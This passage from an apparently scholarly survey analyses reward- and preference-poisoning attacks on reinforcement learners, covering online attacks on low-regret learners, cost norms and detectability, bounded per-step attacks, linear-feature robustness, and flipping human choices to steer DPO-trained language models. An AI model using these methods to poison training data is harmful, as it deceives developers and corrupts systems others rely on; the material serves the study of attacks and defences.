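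Regret, measured in the altered environment, then limits how often the learner can depart from the target. By the identity used for the neighbours, every off-target action there has a Q-value at least ε/μ_max below that of the target's action, where μ_max is the largest share of time any neighbour spends in the state where it departs. Each departure therefore adds at least this much to the regret, once its later consequences are counted. Adding up over the whole run gives

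expected number of departures ≤ (μ_max/ε) · (expected regret + 2 max |V(s)|).

The term with V accounts for whether the run starts and ends in good or bad states. If regret grows more slowly than T, so does the number of departures from the target policy, and the average mismatch goes to zero. A guarantee of low regret for the learner is therefore also a guarantee for the attacker. The attacks on bandits in 2018 and 2019 relied on the same fact, but with several states the attacker needs an altered environment in which the target policy is best in every state.

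The guarantee can take a long time to mean anything. The simulations use UCRL, an algorithm that keeps track of all the environments consistent with its experience and plans for the most favourable one. With probability 1 − p, its regret is at most

34 d |S| √(|A| T log(T/p)),

where d is the number of steps it takes, on average, to travel between the two states that are furthest apart. Take four states, two actions, d = 3, a margin of 0.1 and p = 0.05, and set μ_max to 1. The resulting limit on departures is larger than the number of steps until T reaches about 800 million. The theorem establishes that the attack eventually works against such a learner, but gives little idea of how soon.

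For discounted rewards, the extended version replaces regret with a count of suboptimal steps, in which the learner takes an action that no nearly optimal policy would take. If "nearly optimal" means within ε of optimal, the target is the only such policy in the altered environment, so the count is the number of steps on which the learner departs from it. Using this count makes the result apply to Q-learners.

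### Paying at every step

The attacker changes a planning agent's environment once. Against an online learner, the attacker has to intervene each time the learner takes an action whose reward or transitions the attack alters. The average cost is the sum of these interventions over the run, divided by the run's length T.

As with bandits, an attacker who changes the reward for following the target policy must intervene at almost every step of a successful attack. Rakhsha and colleagues therefore forbid changes when the learner follows the target. The attacker then intervenes only when the learner departs from it, and the total change, measured in the ℓ1 norm, is at most the largest change for any action times the number of departures. Because departures become rarer, the average change per step also goes to zero.

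The running example shows how much this matters. When ε = 1, the bonus x for moving and the deduction y for staying must add up to at least 2. Suppose a learner takes 10,000 steps and stays in 100 of them. The table compares the three ways of reaching x + y = 2 discussed so far.

| Change to the rewards | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm | ℓ∞ norm | Total change over 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2, y = 0 (bonuses only) | 4 | 2.83 | 2 | 19,800 |
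| x = 1, y = 1 (the batch attack) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 10,000 |
| x = 0, y = 2 (off-target only) | 4 | 2.83 | 2 | 200 |

The off-target attack changes the reward table more than the batch attack does when measured in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, and by the same amount in the ℓ1 norm. But it changes no rewards while the learner moves, and its total change over the run is 50 times smaller than the batch attack's.

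The learner faces essentially the same problem in all three cases. The rewards for moving and staying are 2 and 1 in the first row, 1 and 0 in the second, and 0 and −1 in the third, so the rows differ only by a constant added to every reward. Adding such a constant is potential-based shaping with the same potential in both states.

The attacker can make a similar conversion in any environment with discounted rewards. As the first section explained, every reward function that makes a policy optimal consists of a shaping term and a penalty C on the actions the policy avoids. The attacker can keep the penalties and choose the shaping so that the target policy has the same value in every state as under the original rewards. The target's actions then have their original rewards, and only the rewards for other actions change. So forbidding changes to the rewards for the target's actions never makes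 a target policy unattainable. Forbidding changes to the dynamics of those actions can, as the invented environment showed, because dynamics have no counterpart to shaping.

The average cost distinguishes the attacks in this way only under the ℓ1 norm. Rakhsha and colleagues also define it for other norms, as the norm of the list of changes over all steps, divided by T. If an attacker changes every reward by 1, the ℓ2 norm of the changes is √T, so the average cost is 1/√T, which also goes to zero as T grows. Their online simulations use ℓ1.

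As with bandits, a larger margin ε can reduce the total deduction an online attack needs. The bound on the number of departures is proportional to 1/ε, while the deduction for each departure grows with the original gap plus ε. Doubling a small margin roughly halves the bound on departures and hardly changes each deduction, so the bound on the total deduction falls, provided the learner's regret does not rise.

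Limiting the size of each change would favour a different attack. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020), presented at the same conference, restricts how much the attacker may change the reward at any one step. It gives one threshold for this limit below which no attack can succeed and another above which one can. In the running example, a limit of 1.5 per step would rule out x = 0, y = 2 but permit x = y = 1, however often the attacker had to intervene.

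### The online learner in simulation

For the online experiments, Rakhsha and colleagues returned to the four-state chain, set the reward in s₀ to −2.5 and the margin to 0.1, and averaged the results over 20 runs of UCRL. They compared attacks restricted to off-target changes with the unrestricted attacks that had changed the environment least when used against the planning agent, and with no attack.

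Online, the restricted attacks made the learner follow the target policy, and their average cost fell as the run went on. The unrestricted attacks had cost less offline, but online their total cost grew in proportion to the number of steps. This reversal occurred with both reward and dynamics poisoning, in the nine-state environment as well, and even when the attacker had used the ℓ1 norm to choose its altered environment. That norm counts a change once for each state and action, however often the learner will encounter it, so minimising it in advance is no substitute for forbidding on-target changes.

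The extended version by Rakhsha and colleagues adds a Q-learner with discounted rewards, under joint attacks on rewards and dynamics. The restricted attack was again effective at low cost, but its average mismatch and average cost levelled off instead of continuing to fall. This Q-learner takes a random action with probability 0.001 throughout. Whenever such an action departs from the target policy, the attacker has to alter the feedback, because otherwise the learner would gradually find out that the other actions are better than they had seemed.

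Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not show which learning algorithms are most vulnerable. They tested one algorithm for each kind of reward, on environments with four and nine states, and left large and continuous environments to future work.

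## What the attack research kept from policy teaching and what it changed

### The citation record

The 2019 paper on policy poisoning by Ma and colleagues has 22 references, but none are to the papers on policy teaching by Zhang, Parkes and Chen. It also doesn't cite Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, the source of the inequalities in policy teaching. It shares only one reference with the main 2008 paper by Zhang and Parkes, which is the paper on reward shaping by Ng, Harada and Russell. Zhang and Parkes cite it when they suggest future work on agents that learn, while Ma and colleagues cite it for contrast, because their attacker wants the learner to adopt a different policy.

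They considered their work more closely related to research on teaching inverse reinforcement learners, which infer a reward function from demonstrations of behaviour. "Teaching and attacking are mathematically equivalent," they wrote, but they set this research aside because such learners receive no rewards. They also borrowed their two mazes from a 2012 paper by Cakmak and Lopes on teaching sequential tasks. So they knew that an attack could be a form of teaching, but they were thinking of teaching by demonstration rather than by incentives.

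The reviewers of Ma and colleagues at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, did not mention policy teaching either. One thought the paper might be the first on data poisoning in batch reinforcement learning. An additional reviewer, whose comments appear in the meta-review, traced the formulation to earlier work on bandits, which already had an attacker who changes rewards to reach a target, with a norm as the "cost", and asked that the paper credit that work when describing the problem. The authorship also suggests a link to bandit research, since Ma and Zhu had co-written two of the 2018 papers on bandit attacks.

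Huang and Zhu reached similar conditions in the same year. Their discussion of related work covers safe reinforcement learning, accidentally corrupted rewards and deception in cybersecurity, but not policy teaching. Their condition for a successful attack nevertheless contains Ng and Russell's inequality. If the false cost c̃ depends only on the state, it appears on both sides of the condition

c̃(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) > V(s),

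because V(s) is c̃(s) plus the discounted value of what follows under the target policy. Cancelling it and dividing by γ leaves

Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) > Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′),

which is Ng and Russell's inequality for an agent that minimises costs, in its strict form. Anyone who fixes a policy and writes out what makes it optimal will arrive at this condition, so finding it in two papers is weak evidence that one borrowed from the other.

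The first acknowledgements came in 2020. That March, Rakhsha and colleagues cited the main 2008 paper and one of the 2009 papers among "existing works on poisoning attacks against RL". They used "policy teaching" in their title and wrote of "teaching/forcing" the agent, as if the two were the same. An appendix reviews research on teaching reinforcement learning agents, but it covers teaching by demonstration and leaves out Zhang and Parkes, so the paper presents their work only as research on attacks.

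Rakhsha and colleagues also describe the attacker's knowledge of the true rewards as a standard assumption in the poisoning literature. That does not fit Zhang and Parkes, who devoted much of their paper to a principal without this knowledge. The other 2020 paper, by Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues (Haoqi Zhang wrote the policy teaching papers), makes a different mistake by describing the 2008 and 2009 work as attacks on batch learners, in which someone modifies rewards stored in a data set. The agent in the main 2008 paper has no data set and plans from its own rewards plus the incentives.

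The attack researchers most likely derived the problem independently in 2019 and recognised the earlier version in 2020. They could have read the earlier work without citing it, but in 2019 they named a different predecessor and reached the inequalities without Ng and Russell's theorem. Adish Singla co-wrote both 2020 papers but not the 2019 one, so the references may have come through him. Even then, the attack research took little from the earlier work. Rakhsha and colleagues adapted a proof from Ma and colleagues, but they did not use the mixed integer program or the elicitation method of 2008. They may have taken the phrase "policy teaching" from Zhang and Parkes, although Zhu and Singla had been writing about machine teaching for years and could have arrived at it themselves.

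### The two problems compared

The table sets the 2008 problem beside the attacks of 2019 and 2020.

| Element | Policy teaching | Attacks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | A fixed target policy, or the policy worth most to the principal | A fixed target policy, sometimes for only some states | Fixed target kept |
| Condition for success | Inequalities that make the policy optimal | Equivalent inequalities | Kept |
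| Margin | On Q-values | On Q-values or average reward; none in Huang and Zhu | Mostly kept |
| Punishments | Forbidden | Allowed | Ban dropped |
| Spending | Limited by a budget | No payments to limit | Limit dropped |
| Agent's rewards | Unknown, inferred from its responses | Known to the attacker | Elicitation dropped |
| Measure of cost | Expected payments | Norm of the changes, total change over a run, or time off target | Replaced |
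| Agent | Planner | Planner, batch learner or online learner | Learners added |
| What can change | Rewards | Rewards or transition probabilities | Dynamics added |

Removing the budget limit makes it easier to choose a target policy. The principal's search for the most valuable policy is NP-hard because paying for one action leaves less for the others. Someone with no budget limit and no concern about cost could easily find the policy that is best under their own rewards, then change the agent's rewards until the agent prefers it too. Such an attacker therefore loses nothing by starting from a fixed target. The difficulty could return if the attacker had to weigh each policy's value against the size of the change it requires. Huang and Zhu mention a goal of this kind, maximizing the agent's true costs minus the cost of the attack, but they work out only the fixed-target case.

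Success is also less surprising when the attacker fully controls the rewards. A second reviewer of Ma and colleagues' paper thought it "pretty obvious" that such an attacker can produce any policy. A principal with a limited number of gold stars may find that no offer within that limit works. Since an attacker with full control is certain to succeed, the attack papers study how small the change can be.

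The attack research could drop elicitation because a batch learner has no preferences apart from the rewards in its data, which the attacker can overwrite. In policy teaching, the rewards are the agent's own preferences, which remain in force under any offer, so an offer fails if the principal underestimates how much the agent likes staying. An attacker needs the original rewards only to keep the change small, so a wrong estimate would make the attack larger than necessary but would not make it fail. An attacker who could only add to rewards without seeing them would face the principal's problem again.

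Some of the additions had precedents in research with benign aims. The 2009 framework for environment design already used norms to measure changes, and Rabinovich and colleagues had altered transition probabilities. Neither 2020 attack paper cites either work, and Rakhsha and colleagues present the manipulation of dynamics as a key novelty. Zhang and Parkes had also proposed future research on learning agents and on changes to the physical environment. The attack papers address both, though apparently not as a continuation of the 2008 programme. Their more distinctive contributions concern agents that learn from samples. The most important is the result that an attacker can steer an online learner without knowing its algorithm, as long as the learner has low regret.

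### From payments to alterations

The principal's cost is what the principal gives up, such as money or television time, but an attacker who changes a number in a file gives up nothing comparable. The attack cost instead measures how far the altered numbers are from the true ones, as a proxy for the risk of detection.

The two kinds of cost can rank the same changes differently. In the running example with ε = 1, a principal who may not punish has to pay a bonus of x = 2 for each move. If punishments were allowed, the principal could instead announce a deduction of y = 2 for staying. The agent would no longer stay, so the principal would pay nothing and never have to make the deduction. The ban on punishments is therefore why the principal has to pay, and the budget only limits how much. A norm of the changes to the reward table does not distinguish the two methods.

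The cumulative cost of an online attack is closer to how the principal counts costs, because it includes only changes that the learner encounters. A deduction for an action the learner never takes adds nothing to either total. But the online cost still weights a bonus and a deduction of the same size equally, and it does not discount later changes.

Huang and Zhu first define attack cost broadly. It can be a discounted sum of the distances between true and false signals, or a count of how often the attacker intervenes. It can also be infinite for any change in states the attacker cannot reach. When they compute an attack, however, they minimise a norm, partly because, as they point out, minimising the number of altered entries in the cost table would be a combinatorial problem, which is generally much harder to solve.

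Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues define cost in yet another way, as the expected number of rounds in which the learner's Q-values do not yet favour the target policy. They cap the change to each reward, but within that cap a low-cost attack may make large changes to work quickly. An attack with a low cost under one paper's definition can therefore have a high cost under another's.

### Whether a small norm means a hidden attack

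Rakhsha and colleagues assume that an attacker who wants to avoid detection will minimise the size of the attack, measured by a norm. Neither their paper nor the other attack papers discussed here model a detector, which would require a test that the victim can run, a threshold for raising the alarm and a rate of false alarms. The papers therefore do not show that an attack with a small norm is hard to detect.

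The second NeurIPS reviewer challenged the way Ma and colleagues had presented their results. The submission divided the norm of the changes by the norm of the altered rewards and obtained ratios that looked small, such as 12 per cent. One objection was the weakness already described, that a constant added to every reward changes the ratio but not the policy. A single large change could also look small once it was divided by the number of records. And it would be more natural to divide by the norm of the original rewards. The reviewer suggested subtracting the mean first:

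‖r − r⁰‖ / ‖r⁰ − mean(r⁰)‖.

The reviewer was pleased with the reply and raised the paper's score. The published version compares the changes with the original rewards, as the reviewer wanted, but does not subtract the mean.

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the reviewer's ratio, because its denominator is the norm of the original rewards after subtracting their mean. In the two-state environment, that norm is 1 and the attack's norm is 2, so the ratio is 200 per cent. But records the attack does not touch can still dilute the ratio. Suppose the same four records belong to a data set with 9,996 others from untouched states, half with a reward of 1 and half with a reward of 0. The denominator rises to 50 and the ratio falls to 4 per cent, although the attacker has still reversed every reward in the two states that matter.

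Such ratios can predict detection poorly. A defender could flag any reward outside the range the task allows. In the first maze, the largest legitimate reward is 2, but the ℓ2 attack raises one reward from 0 to 2.139. The check would catch this attack, even though the change is about 12 per cent of the original rewards. It would miss the attack on the two-state environment, where the ratio is about 141 per cent by the same measure, because that attack only swaps zeros and ones.

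The best way to hide also depends on what the defender does. Suppose a data set has 100 records of moving out of A, all with a reward of 0, and the attacker wants their average to be 1. The attacker can add 1 to every reward or 100 to a single reward, and the ℓ1 norm of the change is 100 either way. A defender who plots the rewards will notice a single reward of 100 but may see nothing odd in a hundred rewards of 1. A defender who compares five randomly chosen records with their source will always catch the attack if every record was changed, but only 5 per cent of the time if one was.

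Ma and colleagues prove that, whatever norm the attacker uses to measure the change to the rewards, one of the smallest possible attacks changes every record of the same action in the same state by the same amount. If the original rewards are also the same across those records, this attack meets Huang and Zhu's definition of stealth, which requires only consistency. Under the ℓ1 norm, an attack that concentrates the change in one record can be just as small, but it does not meet their definition.

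The suggestion by Ma and colleagues that sparse attacks can be harder to detect fits the vehicle experiment less well. The original 400 rewards follow a quadratic formula exactly, because the simulation adds noise to the vehicle's motion but not to its rewards. The sparse attack changes only 10 of them, so a defender who looked for a formula that fits nearly all the records could recover the original formula and identify the ten altered records. The ℓ2 attack spreads its changes over the data set. The smallest change that shifts a least-squares fit from one quadratic formula to another moves every reward from the old formula to the new one, so the altered rewards again fit a single formula exactly. The ℓ2 attack is therefore harder to detect by this method, even though it changes more records.

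A norm does measure detectability under some conditions. Suppose every recorded reward contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and the defender knows both the true averages and the pattern of changes to look for. Then the accuracy of the best possible test depends only on the ℓ2 norm of the changes divided by σ. If clean and altered data are equally likely, the best test is wrong about 40 per cent of the time when this ratio is 0.5, and less than 1 per cent of the time when it is 5. The size of the rewards does not matter. A defender needs to know the true values to calculate the norm, and in the two-state environment and the mazes, a defender who knew them would notice any change because the rewards contain no noise.

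### What the agent gains and loses

In the running example, the principal's bonus of 2 for every move raises the agent's value from 10 to 20. The batch attack lowers the learner's true value from 10 to 0, because moving still earns nothing in the real environment.

The next table shows the size of the changes separately from whether they are true. Each row gives one way to reach x + y = 2, and the values are for the policy of always moving.

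| Change | Value the agent expects | Value if the changes are real | Value if the changes are only in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 2, y = 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| x = 1, y = 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| x = 0, y = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every case, the agent adopts the same policy and the inequality holds. The inequality doesn't show whether the agent will receive what it expects or whether it could have refused.

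Deception and coercion can each harm the agent without the other. If someone really deducts 2 whenever the agent stays, the agent is harmed without being deceived, because its best option is now worth 0 instead of 10. If someone falsely promises 2 for every move, staying is still worth 10, but the agent gives it up for a reward that never comes. The ban on punishments protects the principal's agent from the first harm, and the assumption that the principal really pays protects it from the second, but the batch attacker offers neither protection. The principal's agent can also turn the offer down and still have its 10, which is as close as the policy-teaching model comes to consent.

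Deceiving a learner about its alternatives may be harder to expose than deceiving it about its own policy. After the batch attack, the learner predicts a reward of 1 for its first move and receives 0, so it can detect the error almost at once if it compares its predictions with the rewards it receives. After an attack with x = 0 and y = 2, it predicts 0 for moving and receives 0. Its only error is the estimate that staying would earn −1, which the same comparison will not reveal unless the learner departs from the target policy and stays at least once. This attack is nevertheless the larger of the two in the ℓ2 norm.

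Benign intentions do not guarantee consent either. The learner that Rabinovich and colleagues steered did not know that a teacher was changing its environment, and in one experiment the teacher led it on a detour. Zhang and Parkes opposed questioning the agent directly, partly because they considered it intrusive. Under their own method, an agent can decline any offer, but any response reveals something about what it wants, and the principal does not have to tell it this.

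The comparison of 20 with 0 also involves two different kinds of agent. A student or a child has preferences, so they benefit when value rises by their own measure. The batch learner's rewards represent what its developer wants from it, so when its true value drops from 10 to 0, the loss falls on the developer and anyone who relies on the system. These are also the people the attacker has deceived.

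## 2020–2026: Which target policies an attacker can reach, and how learners can be defended

In 2020 Rakhsha and colleagues claimed that their attacks could teach a learner any target policy "under mild conditions". The claim holds for reward poisoning in their model, where the attacker knows the environment and can change the reward for each action in each state separately, by any amount. Later researchers removed these powers and found target policies that an attacker cannot teach with only a small amount of tampering.

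### A limit on each change

Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues allow the attacker to change each reward by at most Δ. The victim is a Q-learner, and the attacker can see its Q-values at every step and adapt to them.

To find out when such an attack must fail, imagine two other learners that go through the same states and actions. One always receives Δ more than the true reward and the other always receives Δ less. The Q-values of the attacked learner stay between theirs. As with a batch learner, this limits the advantage of the best action over the target's action that the attacker can overcome in any state where it wants a particular action. The attack fails if

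Δ < ½(1 − γ) × the largest such advantage.

An attack is always possible if Δ exceeds ½(1 + γ) times the same advantage. Ma and colleagues had already derived both quantities, with an added margin, as bounds on the size of the smallest attack under the ℓ∞ norm. Their attacker fixed the false rewards in advance. The new result extends the lower bound to an attacker who adjusts them in response to the learner.

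In the running example, staying has an advantage of 1 over moving, so the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.95. An attack that always gives the same false reward for the same action works once Δ exceeds 0.5, because the bonus for moving and the deduction for staying can then add up to more than 1.

Zhang and colleagues tested their thresholds on a chain of five states, where the agent receives a reward of −0.1 for each move and 1 for reaching the goal at the right-hand end. The attacker wants the agent to walk left into the wall. The thresholds are 0.0069 and 0.132, but attacks also succeeded with a limit of 0.1, below the upper threshold. Zhang and colleagues did not test limits close to 0.0069. They also used a constant learning rate of 0.9, whereas the theorems assume a rate that shrinks over time.

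The same paper compares fixed attacks, which depend only on the state, the action and the next state, with adaptive ones, which also depend on the learner's current Q-values. With a fixed attack, the attacker has to wait until the learner happens to try the relevant actions, which can take time exponential in the number of states. Suppose the learner on the chain already prefers left everywhere and picks a random action 10 per cent of the time. It then moves right with probability 0.05, and makes four right moves in a row once in 160,000 attempts on average.

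An adaptive attacker can lead the learner to the states the attacker cares about. Zhang and colleagues' attack first teaches the target action in the state furthest from the start, then works back towards nearer states without undoing what it has already taught. In grid worlds, this takes time polynomial in the number of states if the limit Δ is high enough and the attacker cares about only a few states. The bound grows exponentially with the number of states the attacker cares about, k, because it contains the factor (|A|/ε)ᵏ, where |A| is the number of actions and ε here is the learner's probability of acting at random.

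On the five-state chain, a fixed attack with a limit of 0.2 needed about 9,430 of 100,000 steps to install the target policy. With a limit of 1, the adaptive attack needed about 30 steps, and a version refined by reinforcement learning needed 13. Raising the limit helped the fixed attacks only a little, so the different limits do not explain the gap. But with a limit of 0.1, the adaptive attacks were no faster than the fixed ones. How quickly an attacker can teach a policy therefore depends on both the size of the permitted changes and what the attacker can see.

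### Rewards that must stay in range

Many rewards have a natural range. A click is 0 or 1, and a rating has a minimum and a maximum. Earlier attackers could change the rewards for the actions the target policy takes and stay within such a range, or they could leave those rewards alone and lower the rewards for other actions without limit.

In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied a learner that goes through T episodes of H steps each. They required the attacker to keep rewards within the range and leave the target's rewards unchanged. They proved that, under these restrictions, an attacker who changes only rewards cannot reach some target policies.

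A made-up two-step episode shows why. The target policy goes left, which earns 0.5, and then takes an action that earns 0.1, for a total of 0.6. Going right leads to a different room, where the target policy's action earns 0.9. The attacker can lower the reward for going right to no less than 0, and it may not change the 0.9, because the agent earns that by following the target policy in that room. Going right therefore still earns at least 0.9 in total, more than the 0.6 for going left, so the agent goes right. Without this limit, the attacker could succeed by setting the reward for going right below −0.3.

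Rangi and colleagues also consider an attacker who can replace the learner's action with another available one before the environment responds. This power is not enough on its own either. If the episode has a single step and the target is the worst action, replacing the other actions can make them as bad as the target but never worse.

An attacker who can change both actions and rewards can always reach the target policy. Whenever the learner departs from the target, the attacker carries out the target's action instead and reports a reward of 0. The learner's choices then don't affect which states it visits, and with each departure it loses the reward it would have received for complying. If that reward is at least m on average in every state, the number of departures is at most the learner's regret divided by m. For a learner with regret of order √T, the number of replaced actions and the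 total change to the rewards are therefore also of order √T, apart from logarithmic factors and factors that depend on H and m.

This attacker needs no knowledge of the environment. From the first step, the environment executes the target policy whatever the learner does, so the false rewards serve only to make the learner itself choose that policy.

Replacing actions has limits in other models too. Liu and Lai (2021), in *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning*, prove that their attack works only under an assumption that restricts the target policy. They warn that without it the attack may fail, or the number of actions it must replace may grow in proportion to the length of the run.

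### The price of not knowing the environment

The attacks of 2020 relied on knowing the true rewards and transition probabilities. In *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Rakhsha, Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues studied an attacker who knows neither these nor the learner's algorithm and faces a series of learners in the same environment. The attacker must estimate the rewards and the transitions, because together they determine how much better other policies are than the target policy. The principal of 2008, by contrast, had to discover what the agent wanted.

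Rangi and colleagues work out the cost of this attack for learners whose regret is of order √T. With L learners that each run for T steps, the total change to the rewards is of the order of

T log L + L√T.

Dividing by L gives an average of (T log L)/L + √T for each learner. The second term would remain even if the attacker had full knowledge. The first comes from the attacker's lack of knowledge, and it shrinks as the attack is spread over more learners. If constants are ignored and each run lasts a million steps, the first term falls to the size of the second only after about 9,000 learners. An attacker with few learners to target would have to tamper with a large share of the steps.

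For episodic learning with unbounded rewards, Rangi and colleagues report an attack that needs no prior knowledge of the environment and a total change of only about √T against a single learner. An attacker's ignorance therefore does not by itself protect the learner. It matters more when the attacker is restricted in other ways, because an attacker who can lower rewards without limit can simply lower them more than necessary.

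Attackers who know neither the learning algorithm nor the environment's dynamics have also succeeded against learners that use neural networks. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) changed the rewards in a small fraction of training steps and made several widely used algorithms learn poor policies in simulated control tasks. The attacker's only goal was to make the learner do badly, which many policies achieve, so the results give little evidence about whether such an attacker could teach one particular policy.

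### When actions share features

A table has a separate entry for each action in each state, but most practical learners describe states and actions by features, which lets them generalise. For these learners, a false reward for one action also changes the estimates for similar actions.

Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, study this effect in linear Markov decision processes. Each state-action pair has a list of d features, φ(s, a). Its reward is the weighted sum φ(s, a)·θ, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. An attacker looks for false weights θ† to put in place of θ. Whether a cheap attack exists depends on the largest value of ε that satisfies three constraints:

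- Margin: under the false weights, the target's action has a Q-value at least ε higher than any other action, in every state the target policy visits.
- No on-target change: φ(s, π†(s))·θ† = φ(s, π†(s))·θ in those states, so the target's actions keep their true rewards.
- Bounded parameters: the ℓ2 norm of θ† is at most √d, the same limit that applies to the true weights.

In episodes with several steps, each step has its own weights, and the constraints apply to all of them. With the target policy fixed, the margin and the ban on on-target changes are linear in the unknowns and the bound on the norm is quadratic, so this is a convex quadratic program. Standard software can solve it when there are finitely many states and actions.

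If the optimum ε* is positive, the attacker can report the false rewards whenever the learner deviates from the target policy. A low-regret learner rarely deviates, and the bound on the weights keeps each change small, so the total change grows more slowly than the number of episodes, T.

Shared features can make ε* negative. Suppose a website shows each visitor one of two articles. Article X earns 0.2 on average and article Y earns 0.8, both morning and evening. The attacker wants the site to show X in the morning and Y in the evening. If the site kept a separate entry for each time of day, the attacker could report a reward of 0 whenever the site showed Y in the morning.

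But if the features describe only the article, the learner uses a single estimate for Y in both the morning and the evening. The attacker must leave Y's reward alone in the evening, and must also leave X's reward at 0.2 because the target policy shows X in the morning. The target's morning action therefore loses to Y by 0.6, so ε* is −0.6. A few false reports about Y in the morning would barely change the estimate, which also draws on thousands of unaltered reports from the evening.

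In general, the attacker can change only the part of θ that doesn't affect the rewards of the target policy's actions. The attacker therefore can't change the reward of any other action whose features are a combination of the features of the target's actions at the same step of the episode.

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call an environment attackable if an attack that needs little manipulation exists against *every* learner with low regret. To show that an environment is not attackable, they therefore need only one low-regret learner that resists. For negative ε*, they use LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear environments, but with regularisation that grows over time instead of staying constant. They prove that this modified algorithm still has low regret. The impossibility result therefore does not establish that an environment with negative ε* protects standard learners.

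Other learners may remain vulnerable in the same environment. A learner that kept separate estimates for the morning and the evening could also achieve low regret on the website, but the attacker could steer it by lowering Y's reward in the morning. The protection therefore depends on both the environment and how the learner generalises. For ε* = 0, the argument covers only attacks that follow the pattern of the quadratic program.

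Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also state that their program reproduces the upper threshold of Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues if a limit on each change replaces the bound on the weights. This does not hold in the running example. With a limit of 0.96, just above the threshold of 0.95, an attacker can both raise the reward for moving and lower the reward for staying. But the program does not allow changes to the reward for moving, and deducting 0.96 from the reward for staying is not enough to cancel its advantage of 1. Zhang and colleagues measure an attack by how long it takes, not by how much it changes the rewards, so their attacker has no reason to avoid on-target changes.

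### Tests with learned features

Few realistic tasks are linear in features known in advance. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to find features under which a task is approximately linear, then solved the quadratic program for those features. They tested the method on three simulated control tasks and FrozenLake, a small grid world. In Half-Cheetah, one of the control tasks, a two-legged robot is meant to run forwards and the attacker wants it to run backwards.

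Training produced different features on each run, so the program classified some versions of the same task as attackable and others as robust. For each task, the researchers attacked 100 versions of each kind over 20,000 episodes. They checked whether the total change to the rewards levelled off and whether the learner ended up doing what the attacker wanted. The table gives the share of versions whose outcome matched the prediction.

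| Task | Attackable: total change levelled off | Attackable: attacker reached its goal | Robust: total change did not level off | Robust: attacker missed its goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The predictions were accurate, but they concern the learned features rather than the tasks themselves, so whether Half-Cheetah is attackable or robust depends on how it is represented. The researchers collected different versions of the features partly by stopping training early. Features from unfinished training may also make any policy harder to learn well, which could explain some of the attacker's failures.

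The criteria for success were also loose. In Half-Cheetah, the attack counted as successful if the robot's average speed was negative, and in MountainCar if the car's average position was to the left of its starting point. A learner could meet either criterion without learning the exact target policy.

In a separate test on artificial environments, the researchers added noise to the reward weights and checked whether ε* kept its sign. At the highest noise level, the sign stayed the same in at least 98 per cent of clear cases but in only 60 per cent of cases where ε* was close to zero. Even a small amount of noise in the features often reversed the sign.

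The paper also presents an attack for someone who must first estimate the environment. Under a long list of assumptions, the attack cost grows with T^(3/4), where T is the number of episodes. For a million episodes, T^(3/4) is about 31,600, compared with 1,000 for √T. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues acknowledge that an attack may exist even if this method finds none.

### Choices instead of rewards

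Developers often train language models on human preferences instead of numerical rewards. People choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on these choices and then use it to train the language model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to the choices.

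Nika and colleagues (2025) extended attacks with a target policy to preference data in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, whose title applies the 2008 term "policy teaching" to an attack. Their attacker adds invented comparisons to an existing data set, and the difficulty of the attack is measured by how many it has to add. According to Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, the earlier paper's main conclusion is that this number grows in proportion to the size of the original data set.

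Yang and colleagues study an attacker who can reverse some of the recorded choices but cannot add anything. The attacker tries to flip as few choices as possible while making DPO learn a policy within a set distance of the target. They assume a log-linear policy, in which the probability of a response depends on a weighted sum of its features.

DPO minimises a loss, and at the minimum the gradient of the loss is zero. Each comparison contributes one term to the gradient. The key result is that flipping a choice changes its term by

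β × (features of the preferred response − features of the other response),

where β is a fixed setting of the training method. The change does not depend on the policy's current weights. The reason is that the two versions of the term contain σ(−u) and σ(u), where σ is the logistic function, and σ(u) + σ(−u) is always 1. The attacker can therefore calculate the gradient g† of the clean loss at the target policy and look for a set of flips whose changes add up to −g†.

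Suppose, for example, that the only feature is length, and that people compared a long and a short response 100 times and chose the long one 80 times. Without regularisation, the learner fits a probability of 0.8 that people prefer the long response. To lower this to 0.3, the attacker has to flip 50 choices, so that only 30 favour the long response. If it could only add comparisons, it would need 167 new ones in favour of the short response, since 80/267 is about 0.3. With twice as much data in the same proportions, it would need twice as many flips or additions.

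An attacker who changes rewards can set them to any number, but one who changes choices can only flip each choice or leave it alone. With 100 choices, the attacker can only produce whole percentages and so cannot reach a target of 30.5%. With many features, it is NP-hard in general to decide whether any set of flips comes close enough to the target.

The features have a norm of at most 1, so a single flip can change the gradient by at most 2β. A successful attack therefore needs at least

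(‖g†‖ − ε)/(2β)

flips, where ε is the permitted error in the gradient. In the example, with no permitted error, this gives 25 flips, half the true number, because the formula allows for comparisons in which the features differ by up to 2.

The bound helps explain why the share of comparisons an attacker must flip stays about the same as the data set grows. The clean gradient is a sum over all comparisons, so it usually grows in proportion to their number, and the number of flips needed grows with it.

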